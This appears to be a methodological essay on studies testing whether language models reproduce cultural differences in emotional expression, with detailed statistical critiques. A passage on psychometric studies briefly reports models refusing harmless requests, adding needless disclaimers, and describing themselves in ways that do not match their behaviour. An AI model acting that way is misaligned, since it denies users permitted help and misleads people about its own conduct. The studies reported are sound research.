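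Predictions for particular events would be better. After a personal success, the European American persona should express pride more than closeness, and by a larger margin than the Latin American personas do. After bad news about a friend, the Latin American personas should show the larger margin of closeness over pride, and the European American persona the larger margin of anger over guilt. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report results by event in an appendix, but these do not count toward the score.

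### Checking the predictions against the source

*Emotionally expressive interdependence in Latin America* found, according to its abstract, that European Americans "favored positive socially disengaging emotions, such as pride." In H2a, Bhattacharyya and colleagues predict that both groups will favor positive *engaging* emotions. Someone who read only the abstract might conclude that H2a reverses the result.

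The rest of the abstract's sentence mostly resolves the conflict by adding that the preference appeared "especially in response to personally favorable circumstances." Kitayama and Salvador likewise write that the effect was clearest when something good happened to the participant. H2a describes the average over all four events, while the abstract emphasizes personal success, the one event that goes against that average. Salvador co-wrote both papers, so a simple misreading is unlikely. Even so, a researcher who had only the abstract would probably have written H2a backwards for European Americans.

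The misclassification of anger and guilt in the paper's table of emotions is more serious because it could change the results. Suppose the European American averages in the invented example come from ratings of 2.1 for guilt, 1.9 for shame, 2.5 for anger and 2.7 for frustration. With the correct classification, negative disengaging emotions lead by 0.6 points. Swapping anger and guilt changes the averages to 2.2 for engaging and 2.4 for disengaging emotions, which shrinks the lead to 0.2. That exactly cancels the 0.2-point lead of closeness and friendliness, so the effect predicted by H1b disappears. In general, the mistake reduces the lead by the difference between the anger and guilt ratings.

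The mistake seems to be limited to the table. In their results, Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat guilt and shame as the negative engaging emotions, for example when they describe how Mistral's ratings differ from those of the other models. The column order suggests that someone swapped the two labels. Anyone repeating the experiment should still check which classification the analysis code uses.

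### Pride and shame in three early tests

Earlier work on pride and shame shows that researchers can test one human finding in very different ways. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, started from research suggesting that Americans express pride more openly than Japanese people, who are more accepting of shame. One of their main sources was a study of children in Japan, Korea and the United States. Newer models have long since replaced the ones they tested, but their method of deriving predictions is still instructive.

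They began with embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents words and sentences. Sentences with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings, so researchers can treat them as points in a space and measure the distances between them. Havaldar and colleagues used two versions of XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on text in many languages, and made three predictions:

- English pride would be more pleasant than Japanese pride.
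- English shame would be more unpleasant than Japanese shame.
- English pride would have higher arousal, meaning that it would be more intense or energetic.

To measure pleasantness, they averaged the embeddings of five pleasant emotions, such as "happy" and "delighted," and of five unpleasant ones, such as "miserable" and "afraid." They did this in English and Japanese and combined the two, then drew a line from the unpleasant average to the pleasant one. If m is the midpoint of the line and V its direction, a sentence with embedding x has a pleasantness of roughly

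(x − m) · V,

which is its position along the line. They measured arousal in the same way, with emotions such as "astonished" at one end and "sleepy" at the other, and then located "I am proud" and "I am ashamed" in both languages.

English pride came out slightly more pleasant than Japanese pride, and English shame slightly more unpleasant than Japanese shame, but English pride did not have higher arousal. Havaldar and colleagues called the results inconclusive, which is reasonable given that each model had only four points. The predictions also don't follow directly from the human research, which was about how openly people show pride and how acceptable they find shame, whereas the embeddings represent word meanings. A society can discourage boasting and still have a word for pride that describes a very pleasant feeling.

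Their next test used sentences closer to what people say. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, six scenarios such as "I received an award in front of my coworkers," each followed by "I feel proud," "I feel happy," "I feel ashamed" or "I feel embarrassed," and added up the log probabilities the model assigned to each token in the second sentence. They predicted that "proud" and "happy" would be more likely in English, and "ashamed" and "embarrassed" more likely in Japanese, but found no consistent pattern.

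Their published figures suggest this comparison could not have worked. In five of the six scenarios, all four emotions were more likely in the same language. When a colleague received the award, for instance, the log probability of "I expect he feels proud" was −29.2 in English and −14.0 in Japanese, which makes the Japanese sentence about four million times more likely. Cultural attitudes to pride can't explain a gap that large, especially since "ashamed" was also far more likely in Japanese. The numbers mostly reflect how predictable each sentence is in its own language.

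A fairer comparison is between the lead of "proud" over "ashamed" in each language, and the prediction would be a larger lead in English. In the published figures, the lead is larger in Japanese in all three scenarios where the speaker is praised (after a teacher's compliment, for example, it is 9.6 in Japanese and 7.6 in English). It is larger in English in the three scenarios where someone else is praised, though in one of them by less than 0.1. If "embarrassed" replaces "ashamed," the lead is larger in Japanese in all six scenarios.

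This might mean GPT-3 had the cultural difference backward. It might also mean the Japanese phrase for "embarrassed" is rarer or consists of more pieces, either of which would lower its probability. To separate these explanations, a researcher could measure the probability of each feeling after a neutral event, such as taking the bus to work, and see how much the award changes that probability.

For the third test, Havaldar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write one-sentence answers to 19 questions based on research by the psychologist Batja Mesquita. Most had little to do with pride or shame, such as those asking how one would feel about turning down a neighbor's food or having guests who kept their shoes on. Only the questions about sharing an excellent or terrible test result came close to the original finding. The researchers indicated the culture either by adding a sentence such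 as "You live in Japan" to an English prompt or by asking the question in that culture's language.

Eight volunteers, two for each of English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, rated from 1 to 7 how well the answers matched what a native speaker would say. English answers received the highest ratings. For Chinese and Japanese, answers received lower ratings when the question was in that language than when an English prompt named the country. When asked in English how someone living in Japan would feel about confronting a friend at the friend's home, GPT-4 described feeling nervous but determined to resolve the problem. When asked in Japanese, it called the confrontation fun and exciting, which the volunteers judged culturally inappropriate.

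The two volunteers for each language mostly agreed, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.90, but they gave each answer one score covering both phrasing and content. A low score for a Japanese answer could mean that the wording sounded unnatural, that a Japanese person would not feel that way, or both.

Havaldar and colleagues concluded that GPT-4, when prompted in Japanese, responds like an American who is fluent in Japanese but does not know the culture. The ratings support only half of this claim about the model's default. The answers seemed wrong to Japanese speakers, but no Americans rated them. Many Americans would presumably also find it odd to look forward to confronting a friend at home. Asking American volunteers to rate translations of the Japanese answers would have tested whether those answers seem right to Americans.

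## Matching the situations and the form of the answer

Few of the questions in Havaldar and colleagues' last test concerned pride or shame, so most of the answers could neither confirm nor refute their prediction. A test needs every human group and the model to respond to the same or equivalent events. The form of the answer matters too, because a model can give different results when it rates emotions than when it chooses between them.

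Researchers can obtain situations in four ways:

| Source of the situations | Main gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The human study's own wording | Direct comparison with the published human ratings | There are few situations, and the model may have read the study during training |
| New situations of the same type | More situations, which the model is unlikely to have seen | New wording can change what the question measures |
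| Situations collected in each culture | No single culture decides what counts as a typical event | Effects of the situations get mixed up with effects of culture unless every group responds to all of them |
| Situations on which cultures are known to differ | A model that ignores culture gets a low score | Cultures seem to differ more often than they do |

### Reusing or rewriting the human study's situations

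Bhattacharyya and colleagues reused the four situations from Salvador's questionnaire, which contain almost no detail. One is "You succeeded in an exam or assignment." They consider this an advantage, since extra details could unintentionally influence the model. But people fill in missing details from their own lives. Two hundred participants may think of 200 different exams, which vary in difficulty and in who was waiting to hear the result. A model given the sentence 190 times has no personal experience to draw on and may describe much the same typical success every time. Some of the variation among people, and perhaps some of the difference between countries, could come from details that the prompt leaves out.

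Reusing the wording also preserves any mismatch between the original translations. The Spanish version of the exam situation means roughly "when an exam or assignment has gone well for you," which gives the person less credit than "you succeeded." Since whether people felt they had caused an event mattered in Miyamoto's study, this shift could plausibly affect pride as well. The comparison between model and people is still fair because both received the same sentences, but the wording may explain part of the difference between the Spanish-speaking and English-speaking groups.

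New situations make it less likely that a model is repeating a published result, but they can introduce other problems, such as naming emotions in the situation itself. In *Analyzing Cultural Representations of Emotions in LLMs through Mixed Emotion Survey*, Dudy, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) started from Miyamoto's survey, which had 13 situations involving success, failure or a transition. They had ChatGPT write five new successes and five new failures based on the original examples. In one success, you receive a promotion, "which makes you happy," while a colleague receives a warning, "leaving you with mixed emotions." In one failure, a popular friend fills you with pride while you feel left out, and the text also names admiration and disappointment.

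Respondents then rate how strongly they would feel happiness, pride and other emotions. A model could report mixed emotions just by repeating information already in the situation. Dudy and colleagues acknowledge that the content of the situations may have biased the results, but point out that the bias was the same in all experiments and the models' answers still showed no consistent pattern.

A bias that is the same in both languages can still hide a difference between them. Suppose that, without the hint, a model would rate the fear of troubling someone at 4 in Japanese and 2 in English, and that the hint raises any lower rating to 4. The model would then answer 4 in both languages. The limited agreement with human results that Dudy and colleagues found may therefore be due as much to the situations they used as to the models.

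A researcher could remove the hint by writing, "You receive an excellent review and a promotion. A colleague receives a warning for poor performance." Running both versions would show how much the hint affects the model's answers. The researcher should also give the new situations to people in both countries, since Miyamoto's participants never rated them and might have reacted to them differently.

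### Collecting situations in several cultures

Cultural psychologists call Miyamoto's procedure situation sampling: new participants in every culture respond to events that people in all of the cultures have described. The same method can separate the effect of a persona from the effect of the situations. If p is the persona and c is the culture that supplied the situations, the average rating is

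y(p, c) = m + P(p) + C(c) + I(p, c).

Here m is the overall average, P(p) is the persona's effect, and C(c) is how much situations from culture c raise ratings for every persona. I(p, c) is any extra effect of combining a particular persona with situations from a particular culture, such as a Japanese persona responding to Japanese situations. If the Japanese persona sees only Japanese situations and the American persona sees only American ones, the researcher cannot separate P from C.

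The origin of the material seems to matter. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (2026) tested six language models on data from 15 countries. The models' performance depended more on the country of the person expressing the emotion than on that of the person interpreting it. A set of situations from a single country could therefore make a model look better or worse than a broader set would.

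Belay, Haj Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built *CULEMO*, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with reference answers for comparing models) covering the United States, Mexico, Germany, Ethiopia, India and the United Arab Emirates. They wrote some events themselves, found others on the web or with language models, and asked representatives of each language to propose events distinct from those of other countries. This produced 400 questions of the form "How would you feel when...?", on topics from family and food to religion and work. None contains an emotion word, which avoids the problem with Dudy's situations. They wrote the questions in English and translated them into Arabic, Amharic, German, Hindi and Spanish, and native speakers checked the translations.

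At least five people from each country answered each question with joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or "neutral," meaning no specific emotion. The majority answer became that country's reference answer. It was "neutral" for 87% of the questions in Germany, 58% in the Emirates and 50.5% in the United States. The share of questions on which two countries had the same reference answer ranged from 29% (Germany and India) to 55% (the Emirates with either Germany or Ethiopia).

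Taking the majority answer exaggerates differences between groups, so the German figure of 87% does not mean that Germans feel nothing in 87% of these situations. If each German independently answered "neutral" 73% of the time, at least three out of five would agree on it for about 87% of the questions. The same calculation turns 54% into about 58%, so a 19-point gap between people becomes a 29-point gap between reference answers. The German reference answer is "neutral" even for being accepted as a medical student, where the other five countries have "joy." Perhaps the German participants used "neutral" for any feeling they did not consider strong, in which case the label does not measure the same thing in every country.

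The neutral answers also affect how the models' scores should be interpreted. A program that always output "neutral" would be right 87% of the time for Germany, while the best model in the main test, Ministral 8B, reached 72%. For the Emirates, the same program would score 58%, close to the best model's 61%. For the United States, it would score 50.5%, compared with the best model's 65%. High accuracy for Germany may mean only that a model often outputs "neutral," so a researcher should report this baseline next to the models' scores.

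Individual questions reveal more than the averages. For failing to tip a waiter, the reference answer is guilt in the United States, Mexico, Ethiopia and India, but neutral in Germany and the Emirates. GPT-4 answered "guilt" for all six countries. In the seven examples that Belay and colleagues print, GPT-4 changed its answer from one country to another only once, for a person who arrives ten minutes late to a meeting.

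### Selecting situations because cultures differ

If most situations in a test produce the same reaction everywhere, a model can score well while ignoring culture. Suppose people in two countries react differently to 100 of 1,000 situations. A model that gives the same answer for both countries could still be right 95% of the time. If the test contains only those 100 situations, the model can score at most 50%, because each answer can be right for only one country.

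Dai, Shen and colleagues built a benchmark on this principle in *Tears or Cheers?* (2026). The benchmark, CEDAR ("culturally elicited distinct affective responses"), contains 10,962 items in seven languages. The answers cover 14 emotions, more than twice as many as in CuLEmo, and the researchers tested 17 models.

Choosing only situations where cultures differ makes a test more sensitive, but the score no longer describes ordinary performance. For example, a model might be right on 90% of the situations where two countries are alike and 40% of those where they differ. If one situation in ten is of the second type, the model is right 85% of the time in everyday use, but it scores 40% on a test made only of that type. The test also can't show how much two cultures differ overall, because the researchers chose the items for their differences.

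Selecting situations where the countries' answers differ also selects errors in those answers. In the example with 1,000 situations, suppose the countries' reference answers wrongly disagree on 10% of the 900 shared situations and correctly disagree on 90% of the other 100. The researcher would select 180 items, and in half of them the cultural difference would not exist. The researcher can correct for this by selecting the items with one group of people and taking the reference answers from another. If a researcher uses a language model to suggest the items, the test may also miss cultural differences that are absent from the model's training data, and those are the differences the test most needs to include.

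A single score for such a benchmark can hide very different mistakes. *What Aggregate Accuracy Hides* examines four models on CEDAR in six languages. Some models had similarly low accuracy in Swahili for different reasons. Average accuracy for happiness was relatively high, yet happiness had the largest gap between languages in all four models. For a study of pride or guilt, the accuracy for that emotion in each language is more useful than the overall score.

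CuLEmo and CEDAR are suited to measuring how well a model predicts reactions across many events, but less suited to testing Salvador's or Miyamoto's findings. A single label from CuLEmo's list cannot record that someone is both happy and worried, and the list does not include pride or closeness.

### One emotion at a time or all together

Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked for one emotion per prompt. With four situations, 12 emotions, three personas, six models and 190 repetitions, this came to 164,160 answers. Listing all 12 emotions in each prompt would have reduced the total to 13,680.

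Asking about each emotion in a separate prompt prevents one rating from influencing the next. When a model rates a list of emotions, its earlier ratings are part of the text it uses to produce the next one, so a 6 for happiness may lower the rating for guilt. However, a list is closer to the human procedure, because people who fill in a questionnaire also remember their earlier answers. Researchers who use a list can vary the order of the emotions between repetitions to check whether it affects the ratings.

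The choice also determines which statistics make sense. Bhattacharyya and colleagues treated each of the 190 repetitions as a participant and calculated Cronbach's alpha for each category. For K ratings, it is

α = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of the ratings' variances / variance of their total).

The paper reports alpha values that all lie within about 0.19 of zero, and attributes this mainly to how little the models' answers varied. But separate prompts would produce values near zero even if the answers varied a great deal. The seventeenth rating of closeness and the seventeenth rating of friendliness, for example, came from unrelated conversations. When ratings are independent, the variance of their total equals the sum of their variances, and alpha is zero. The calculation therefore cannot show whether the model treats closeness and friendliness as related emotions.

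The same problem would ruin a test of mixed emotions. Suppose happiness and worry both average 3 on a five-point scale. Every answer might combine moderate happiness with moderate worry, or half might be purely happy and half purely worried. Only ratings from the same answer can distinguish these cases. Dudy and colleagues divided their 24 questions into three parts because the models they tested could not answer them all at once, and assumed the questions did not influence one another. A researcher who has to split a questionnaire should at least keep the positive and negative emotions for each situation together.

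### Making the model choose

In a forced-choice test, the model has to pick one of two options. This removes the response styles that complicate ratings. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked models two kinds of forced-choice question to see whether their results depended on rating scales.

One question gave the model no persona and asked whether a European American or a Latin American would express a given emotion more strongly. Four of the six models now matched the human finding that Latin Americans are more expressive overall. Gemini chose the Latin American 86% of the time, DeepSeek 82%, GPT 74% and Phi 54%, compared with 14% for Mistral and 2% for Qwen.

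Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the models may contain information about Latin American expressiveness that doesn't show in their ratings. But for GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, switching the personas' prompts from Spanish to English was enough to produce the human result on the rating scale. With English prompts throughout, five models matched people on the rating scale and four in the direct comparison. Changing from the rating scale to the direct comparison helped only Phi, and only slightly.

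For the other question, the model did receive a persona and had to choose between an engaging and a disengaging emotion, for example between closeness and pride or between guilt and anger. All six models chose engaging emotions more often than disengaging ones for the Latin American personas, as predicted. Five also did so for the European American persona, which contradicts the human pattern. For that persona, the share of engaging choices was 54% for DeepSeek, 55% for GPT, 57% for Mistral, 64% for Phi and 69% for Qwen, but 45% for Gemini. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that this error is deeply rooted in most of the models, since it persisted when the format changed.

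That conclusion is stronger than the test allows, because a choice doesn't show how strong a preference is. In Salvador's data, wherever engaging and disengaging emotions clearly differed, both groups leaned toward the same type and differed only in how strongly.

A model that always chose the kind of emotion with the higher human average could get every clear preference right and still fail to show the contrast between the groups. Each persona has 32 prompts, half with pleasant and half with unpleasant emotions. Among the 16 pleasant prompts, the model would choose the engaging emotion in 12, all except the four about personal success. Among the unpleasant ones, it would choose anger or frustration in the eight prompts about bad events. The eight about good events show no clear human preference. If the model split those evenly, it would make 16 engaging choices out of 32, or 50%, for both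 European Americans and Latin Americans.

By this standard, DeepSeek and GPT are close to the right answer for European Americans. If a model nearly always repeats its choice, one prompt accounts for about three percentage points, so about three prompts separate these two models from Gemini. The evidence against Qwen and Phi is stronger. Bhattacharyya and colleagues count 16 different prompts for the pleasant emotions and 16 for the unpleasant ones, so each pair of options can have appeared in only one order. A slight preference for the first option could therefore also move the result by several points. They did use both orders when comparing nationalities.

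Salvador's participants never made such choices, so the human pattern for this format has to come from their ratings. For each participant and each pair, a researcher can record which emotion received the higher rating and leave out ties. The resulting percentages would preserve some information about the size of a preference, because a larger average preference usually means more people share it. They would also be a better standard than 50%. Allowing the model to answer "equally" would help with questions such as whether someone would show more guilt or more anger after passing an exam, since a person might well show neither.

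### Gestures, faces and written words

Bhattacharyya and colleagues begin their prompts by telling the model to imagine that it is "like a human, capable of feeling emotions." They also keep the questionnaire's wording about gestures and facial expressions, which for Salvador's participants was an ordinary question about their own behavior. A chatbot that only writes has no face or hands, so its rating can be a prediction of what a Chilean would do but not a description of its own habits of expression.

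The wording is therefore acceptable for testing simulation, and changing it would weaken the match with the human study. It becomes misleading when someone uses the ratings to describe how a chatbot will express emotion to its users. Written emotion appears in words, punctuation and what the writer chooses to mention, which do not correspond neatly to gestures. A person may smile broadly about a promotion but write only "good news, I got the job," while someone who would hide their shame face to face may apologize at length in a message.

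Replacing "gestures or facial expressions" with "what you would write" would suit the model better, but the researcher would need new human ratings. A more direct method is to give people and models the same writing task, such as telling a friend about an exam result in a message. Readers who do not know who wrote each message could then rate how much pride, closeness or guilt it expresses.

### Whether ratings predict what a model writes

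The evidence from other kinds of behavior is mostly discouraging. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits typical of chatbots, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times, and Contreras grouped the answers into five traits. Contreras also collected 2,500 responses to ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the same traits.

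The models described themselves consistently, but their descriptions barely predicted their behavior. The average correlation between a model's rating of itself and people's ratings of its responses was 0.09. Disagreement among the human raters limited the possible correlations, but only to between about 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait. For caution, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. The highest correlation was 0.40, for wordiness, and with only 25 models even that estimate is compatible with no relationship.

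The form of the question also mattered within the questionnaire. Some questions asked models to rate a general tendency, and others described a scenario with four possible responses. Even when both forms concerned the same habit, the resulting rankings of the models were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Consistent ratings therefore do not guarantee that a different kind of question would lead to the same conclusion.

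*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) tried to make the match closer by deriving scenarios from the statements that the models had rated, but still found that the ratings poorly predicted what the models advised. Some mismatches are reasonable, though. A model may rate itself as usually recommending that people consider another person's point of view, then advise against doing so when that person's opinion is harmful. Similarly, a persona can rate pride highly in general but sensibly leave it out of a message to a friend who has just failed.

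Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found that ratings predict behavior better under some conditions. They tested 11 models on risk-taking, honesty, implicit bias and sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what others say. Broad personality questions predicted almost nothing. Questions about the model's intentions and attitudes in the specific task predicted behavior much better when the task followed in the same conversation. Excluding implicit bias, the average correlation was 0.40, similar to what studies of people find. It was highest for honesty (0.67) and lowest for risk-taking in a card game (0.22). For implicit bias it was −0.59, meaning that models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to give more stereotyped answers.

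When the ratings and the task were in separate conversations, the relationship between them disappeared for most models, most sharply for sycophancy. Kocielnik and colleagues explain that behavior heavily dependent on the immediate context may follow the earlier ratings only because they are still in the text the model is continuing. The emotional tone of a chatbot's reply also depends on what the user has just written, so it may well follow the same pattern as sycophancy. Giving the model a persona made its ratings more stable between conversations but did not make its behavior match them. A model with a Chilean persona could therefore rate closeness consistently while the warmth of its messages varied for other reasons.

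None of these experiments measured culturally different emotions, so they do not rule out a useful relationship between a persona's ratings and its writing. A researcher could test for one with Salvador's four events and three nationalities. The model would rate closeness, pride, guilt and anger in one conversation and write a message to a friend in another. Human readers would rate the messages without knowing the persona, and the researcher would check whether personas that rated closeness higher also wrote warmer messages about the same event.

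Using another language model to rate the messages would be cheaper, but a researcher who relied on model judges alone could conclude that the questionnaire predicts behavior when human readers would see little connection. Contreras found that for responsiveness, a trait that includes adapting to the user, models' ratings of themselves correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people.

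## Sampling a model's answers and scoring them against people's

In their main experiment, Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave six models 48 prompts, one for each combination of event and emotion, with each of the three personas. They repeated every prompt 190 times at the model's default temperature and compared the 164,160 answers with the ratings of Salvador's participants.

The models were DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi 4, Mistral 7B, Qwen 3 32B and an OpenAI model that was almost certainly o4-mini, though the paper names it inconsistently. The main text calls it "4o-mini" but cites OpenAI's report on o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The appendix calls it o4-mini and describes it as a reasoning model that runs only at its default temperature. This matches Microsoft's documentation, which says that OpenAI's reasoning models do not support the temperature setting.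 Repeating the experiment with GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason at length before it answers, would test a different kind of model. Newer models have since outperformed all six.

### How the six models scored

For each prediction, a model scores +1 if it matches the human direction, −1 if it reverses that direction and 0 if it shows no significant difference, so the highest possible total is 8.

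| Prediction | GPT | Gemini | DeepSeek | Phi | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1a: Latin Americans express engaging emotions more than disengaging ones | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| H1b: European Americans do the reverse | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| H2a: Among positive emotions, both groups favor engaging ones | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| H2b: The gap in H2a is larger for Latin Americans | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
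| H3a: Among negative emotions, both groups favor disengaging ones | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| H3b: The gap in H3a is larger for European Americans | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| H4: Latin Americans are more expressive overall | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| H5: Both groups express positive emotions more than negative ones | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Sum of these rows | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
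| Total printed in the paper | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Two of the printed totals don't match their columns. The paper's text lists Qwen among the models that showed the human pattern on H3b, which would bring its total to 4. But according to the same text, Mistral reversed that pattern, which would lower its total to 0. Nothing in the paper explains Phi's two extra points.

All six models failed H1b because their European American persona expressed engaging emotions more than disengaging ones. In every model except Qwen, this persona also expressed engaging emotions more strongly than the Latin American personas did, whereas among people, Latin Americans gave the higher ratings. The error comes more from closeness and friendliness than from guilt and shame. The gap between ratings of pleasant and unpleasant engaging emotions was larger in every model than among people. Among people, this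 gap was larger for Latin Americans, but in every model except Phi it was larger for European Americans.

According to the table's rows, none of the six models scored above 3, the total a model could reach while ignoring the persona. Such a model would score 0 on H2b, H3b and H4 combined. On those three, GPT, Mistral and Qwen scored 0, Gemini and DeepSeek scored −1, and Phi scored −3. (Qwen would score +1 if the paper's text is right about H3b.) The personas changed the models' ratings, but mostly not in the way nationality changed people's. The models' points came mainly from matching what the two human groups have in common.

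The results for individual events show where the models went wrong. After a personal success, most models rated pride and self-esteem above closeness and friendliness, as people did, but the gap was wider for Latin Americans, whereas in people it was wider for European Americans. Gemini and Qwen rated closeness above pride when answering as European Americans. After a failure, people rated anger and frustration above guilt and shame, but GPT and Qwen did the reverse and the other models rated the two kinds equally. Most models did match people on one difference between the groups, rating closeness further above pride for Latin Americans than for European Americans after bad events.

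### Comparing two sets of ratings

Bhattacharyya and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test to decide which of two sets of ratings was higher. The test compares every rating in one set with every rating in the other. If a Chilean persona rates closeness 5, 5 and 6, and an American persona rates it 4, 5 and 5, the Chilean rating is higher in five of the nine pairs and equal in four. Counting each tie as half a win gives 7 out of 9, or 78%, compared with 50% if neither set tends to be higher. The test then calculates how often chance alone would produce a result this far from 50%. It uses only the order of the ratings, so the step from 1 to 2 need not mean as much as the step from 5 to 6. The researchers ran the same comparisons on the human data, and all of Salvador's findings held.

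The rank-biserial correlation measures the size of the difference. It is the share of pairs in which one set is higher, minus the share in which it is lower, and it runs from −1 to 1. In the example it is 5/9, or 0.56.

Two sets of ratings can have the same average and still be distributed very differently. Say 20% of people choose 3, 60% choose 4 and 20% choose 5, while a model always answers 4. A person's rating is higher than the model's in 20% of pairs and lower in 20%, so the Mann–Whitney test doesn't detect a difference. The Wasserstein distance captures the difference by measuring the average number of scale points that ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here 40% of the ratings would have to move by one point, so the distance is 0.4.

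The Wasserstein distance has no sign, so it can't show whether a gap runs in the predicted direction. If one group rates closeness half a point above pride and another rates pride half a point above closeness, both gaps can have a distance of 0.5. Mistral rated guilt and shame above anger and frustration, so a larger distance for one of its personas would not mean a larger gap in the direction found in people. A signed difference between averages is safer for testing H2b and H3b.

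The third measure is the effective number of scale points. If p(i) is the share of answers at point i, it is

N = exp(−Σ p(i) ln p(i)),

where points that nobody chooses add nothing to the sum. Equal use of all six points gives 6, and a single repeated answer gives 1. If 80% of the answers are "5" and 20% are "4," N is about 1.65. The measure takes no account of where the answers are on the scale: an even split between 1 and 6 gives 2, and so does an even split between 4 and 5.

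On average, the models used 2.8 effective points when answering as European Americans, 3.3 as Mexicans and 3.2 as Chileans, while people from those groups used 4.9, 5.3 and 5.3. However, Phi and Qwen matched or exceeded the human variety in friendly feelings when answering as Latin Americans.

Even these figures probably overstate how much the models' answers varied, because the researchers apparently combined the four events when they calculated N for each emotion and persona. A model that always rated an emotion 6, 1, 6 and 2 for the four events would have an effective number of 2.8 without ever changing its answer to the same prompt. Something close to this happened when the European American persona had failed a test. Every model gave all four positive social emotions the same rating in all 190 repetitions, whereas people in that situation expressed closeness and friendliness more than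 pride and self-esteem.

The problem extends beyond emotions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) and *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) both cite earlier findings that simulated survey samples vary too little, and the second notes that this can happen even when their averages match people's. A researcher who needs the spread of answers could instead ask the model what percentage of Chileans would choose each rating. Hou and Wang's review, *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), cites evidence that percentages stated by a model can be closer to people's answers than the results of repeated simulation. But asking for percentages tests what the model knows about Chileans rather than how well it answers as one.

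### Why 190 answers are not 190 people

Repeated answers all come from the same model, so collecting more of them cannot correct its errors. If the model's long-run average is m, people's average is h, and the standard deviation of the model's answers is σ, the average of n answers will typically differ from m by about σ/√n. More answers reduce this sampling error but leave the difference m − h unchanged. Hou and Wang make the same point about simulated surveys in general.

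*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) expresses a model's accuracy as a number of people. A model is "worth" r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of r people. For example, if people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 and a model typically misses their average by 0.3 points, it is worth 25 people, because 1.5/√25 = 0.3. It is still worth 25 people whether the researcher sends the prompt 190 times or 19,000 times.

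They asked 16 models to predict how people had answered survey questions, most of them not about emotion. On 961 questions from older surveys, each model was worth between 6 and 23 people. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, each was worth between 7 and 49 people. The best model on the older surveys was Claude Fable 5.2, which is far newer than the models in the emotion test. Averaging two runs of the same model raised its worth by only 1% to 3%.

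Using several models did not help much either. If the 16 models had made unrelated errors, together they would have been worth 207 people on the older surveys. They were actually worth 25, compared with 23 for the best model alone. When the best model missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right.

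The six models in the emotion test also resembled one another more than they resembled people, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.47. This comparison may be unfair to the models. Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculated the correlations over "the entire space of responses," which suggests that they used individual ratings, and people's individual ratings vary more than models' do. Suppose the averages for different questions have a variance of 1, and individual answers vary around them with a variance of 2 for people and 0.2 for models. Two models whose averages exactly matched people's would then correlate at 0.83 with each other but only 0.53 with people. Correlating the averages would remove most of this problem.

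Treating repetitions as people also distorts significance tests. Salvador's team had used analysis of variance, which calculates F, the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried this on GPT's ratings, they counted 570 "participants," or 190 repetitions for each of three personas. The variation remaining after accounting for personas, emotions and events had a standard deviation of only about 0.22 scale points. Dividing by so little variation produced an F of 4,690 for nationality, although nationality explained only 2% of the total variation. With ten times as many repetitions, F would be roughly ten times as large, but nationality would still explain 2% of the variation.

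Two of the effects in this analysis were not small by that second measure, although the paper calls them all small. Whether the emotion matched the event (both pleasant or both unpleasant) unsurprisingly explained 35% of the variation. Differences between personas in how closely emotions matched events explained another 18%.

The researchers replaced analysis of variance with the Mann–Whitney test, which handles nearly constant ratings better but also assumes independent observations. Trivial differences can still be statistically significant. If one persona answers "4" all 190 times and another answers "4" 186 times and "5" four times, their averages differ by only 0.02 points, but the two-sided p-value is about 0.045. The tests of H1 combined more answers, at least 3,040 in each group, so even smaller differences could be significant.

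Bhattacharyya and colleagues used Kendall's W in place of Cronbach's alpha, which had been near zero. W measures how far raters put items in the same order, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. It averaged 0.76 between repetitions of the same model and 0.66 between models, which they interpret as moderate to strong reliability. But unlike alpha, W does not measure whether ratings of related emotions rise and fall together. It is high whenever a model keeps repeating the same order, even if that order is wrong. The high values are further evidence of narrow answers, and they don't show that the questionnaire works for models as it does for people.

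### How many repetitions are enough

The number 190 came from a trial with a single prompt, about expressing closeness after doing poorly on a test. The researchers chose this combination because they expected it to produce especially varied answers. They collected 300 answers from each model except Qwen. From these they drew 20 pairs of samples at each size from 10 to 200, in steps of 10, and compared each pair with the Mann–Whitney test. They describe the threshold as the smallest size at which all 20 p-values were above 0.05.

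This rule does not measure stability. When two samples come from the same pool, the p-value is below 0.05 about 5% of the time at any size. Larger samples resemble each other more closely, but the test also becomes more sensitive to small differences. The chance that all 20 comparisons are clean is therefore about

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

whether each sample contains 20 answers or 200.

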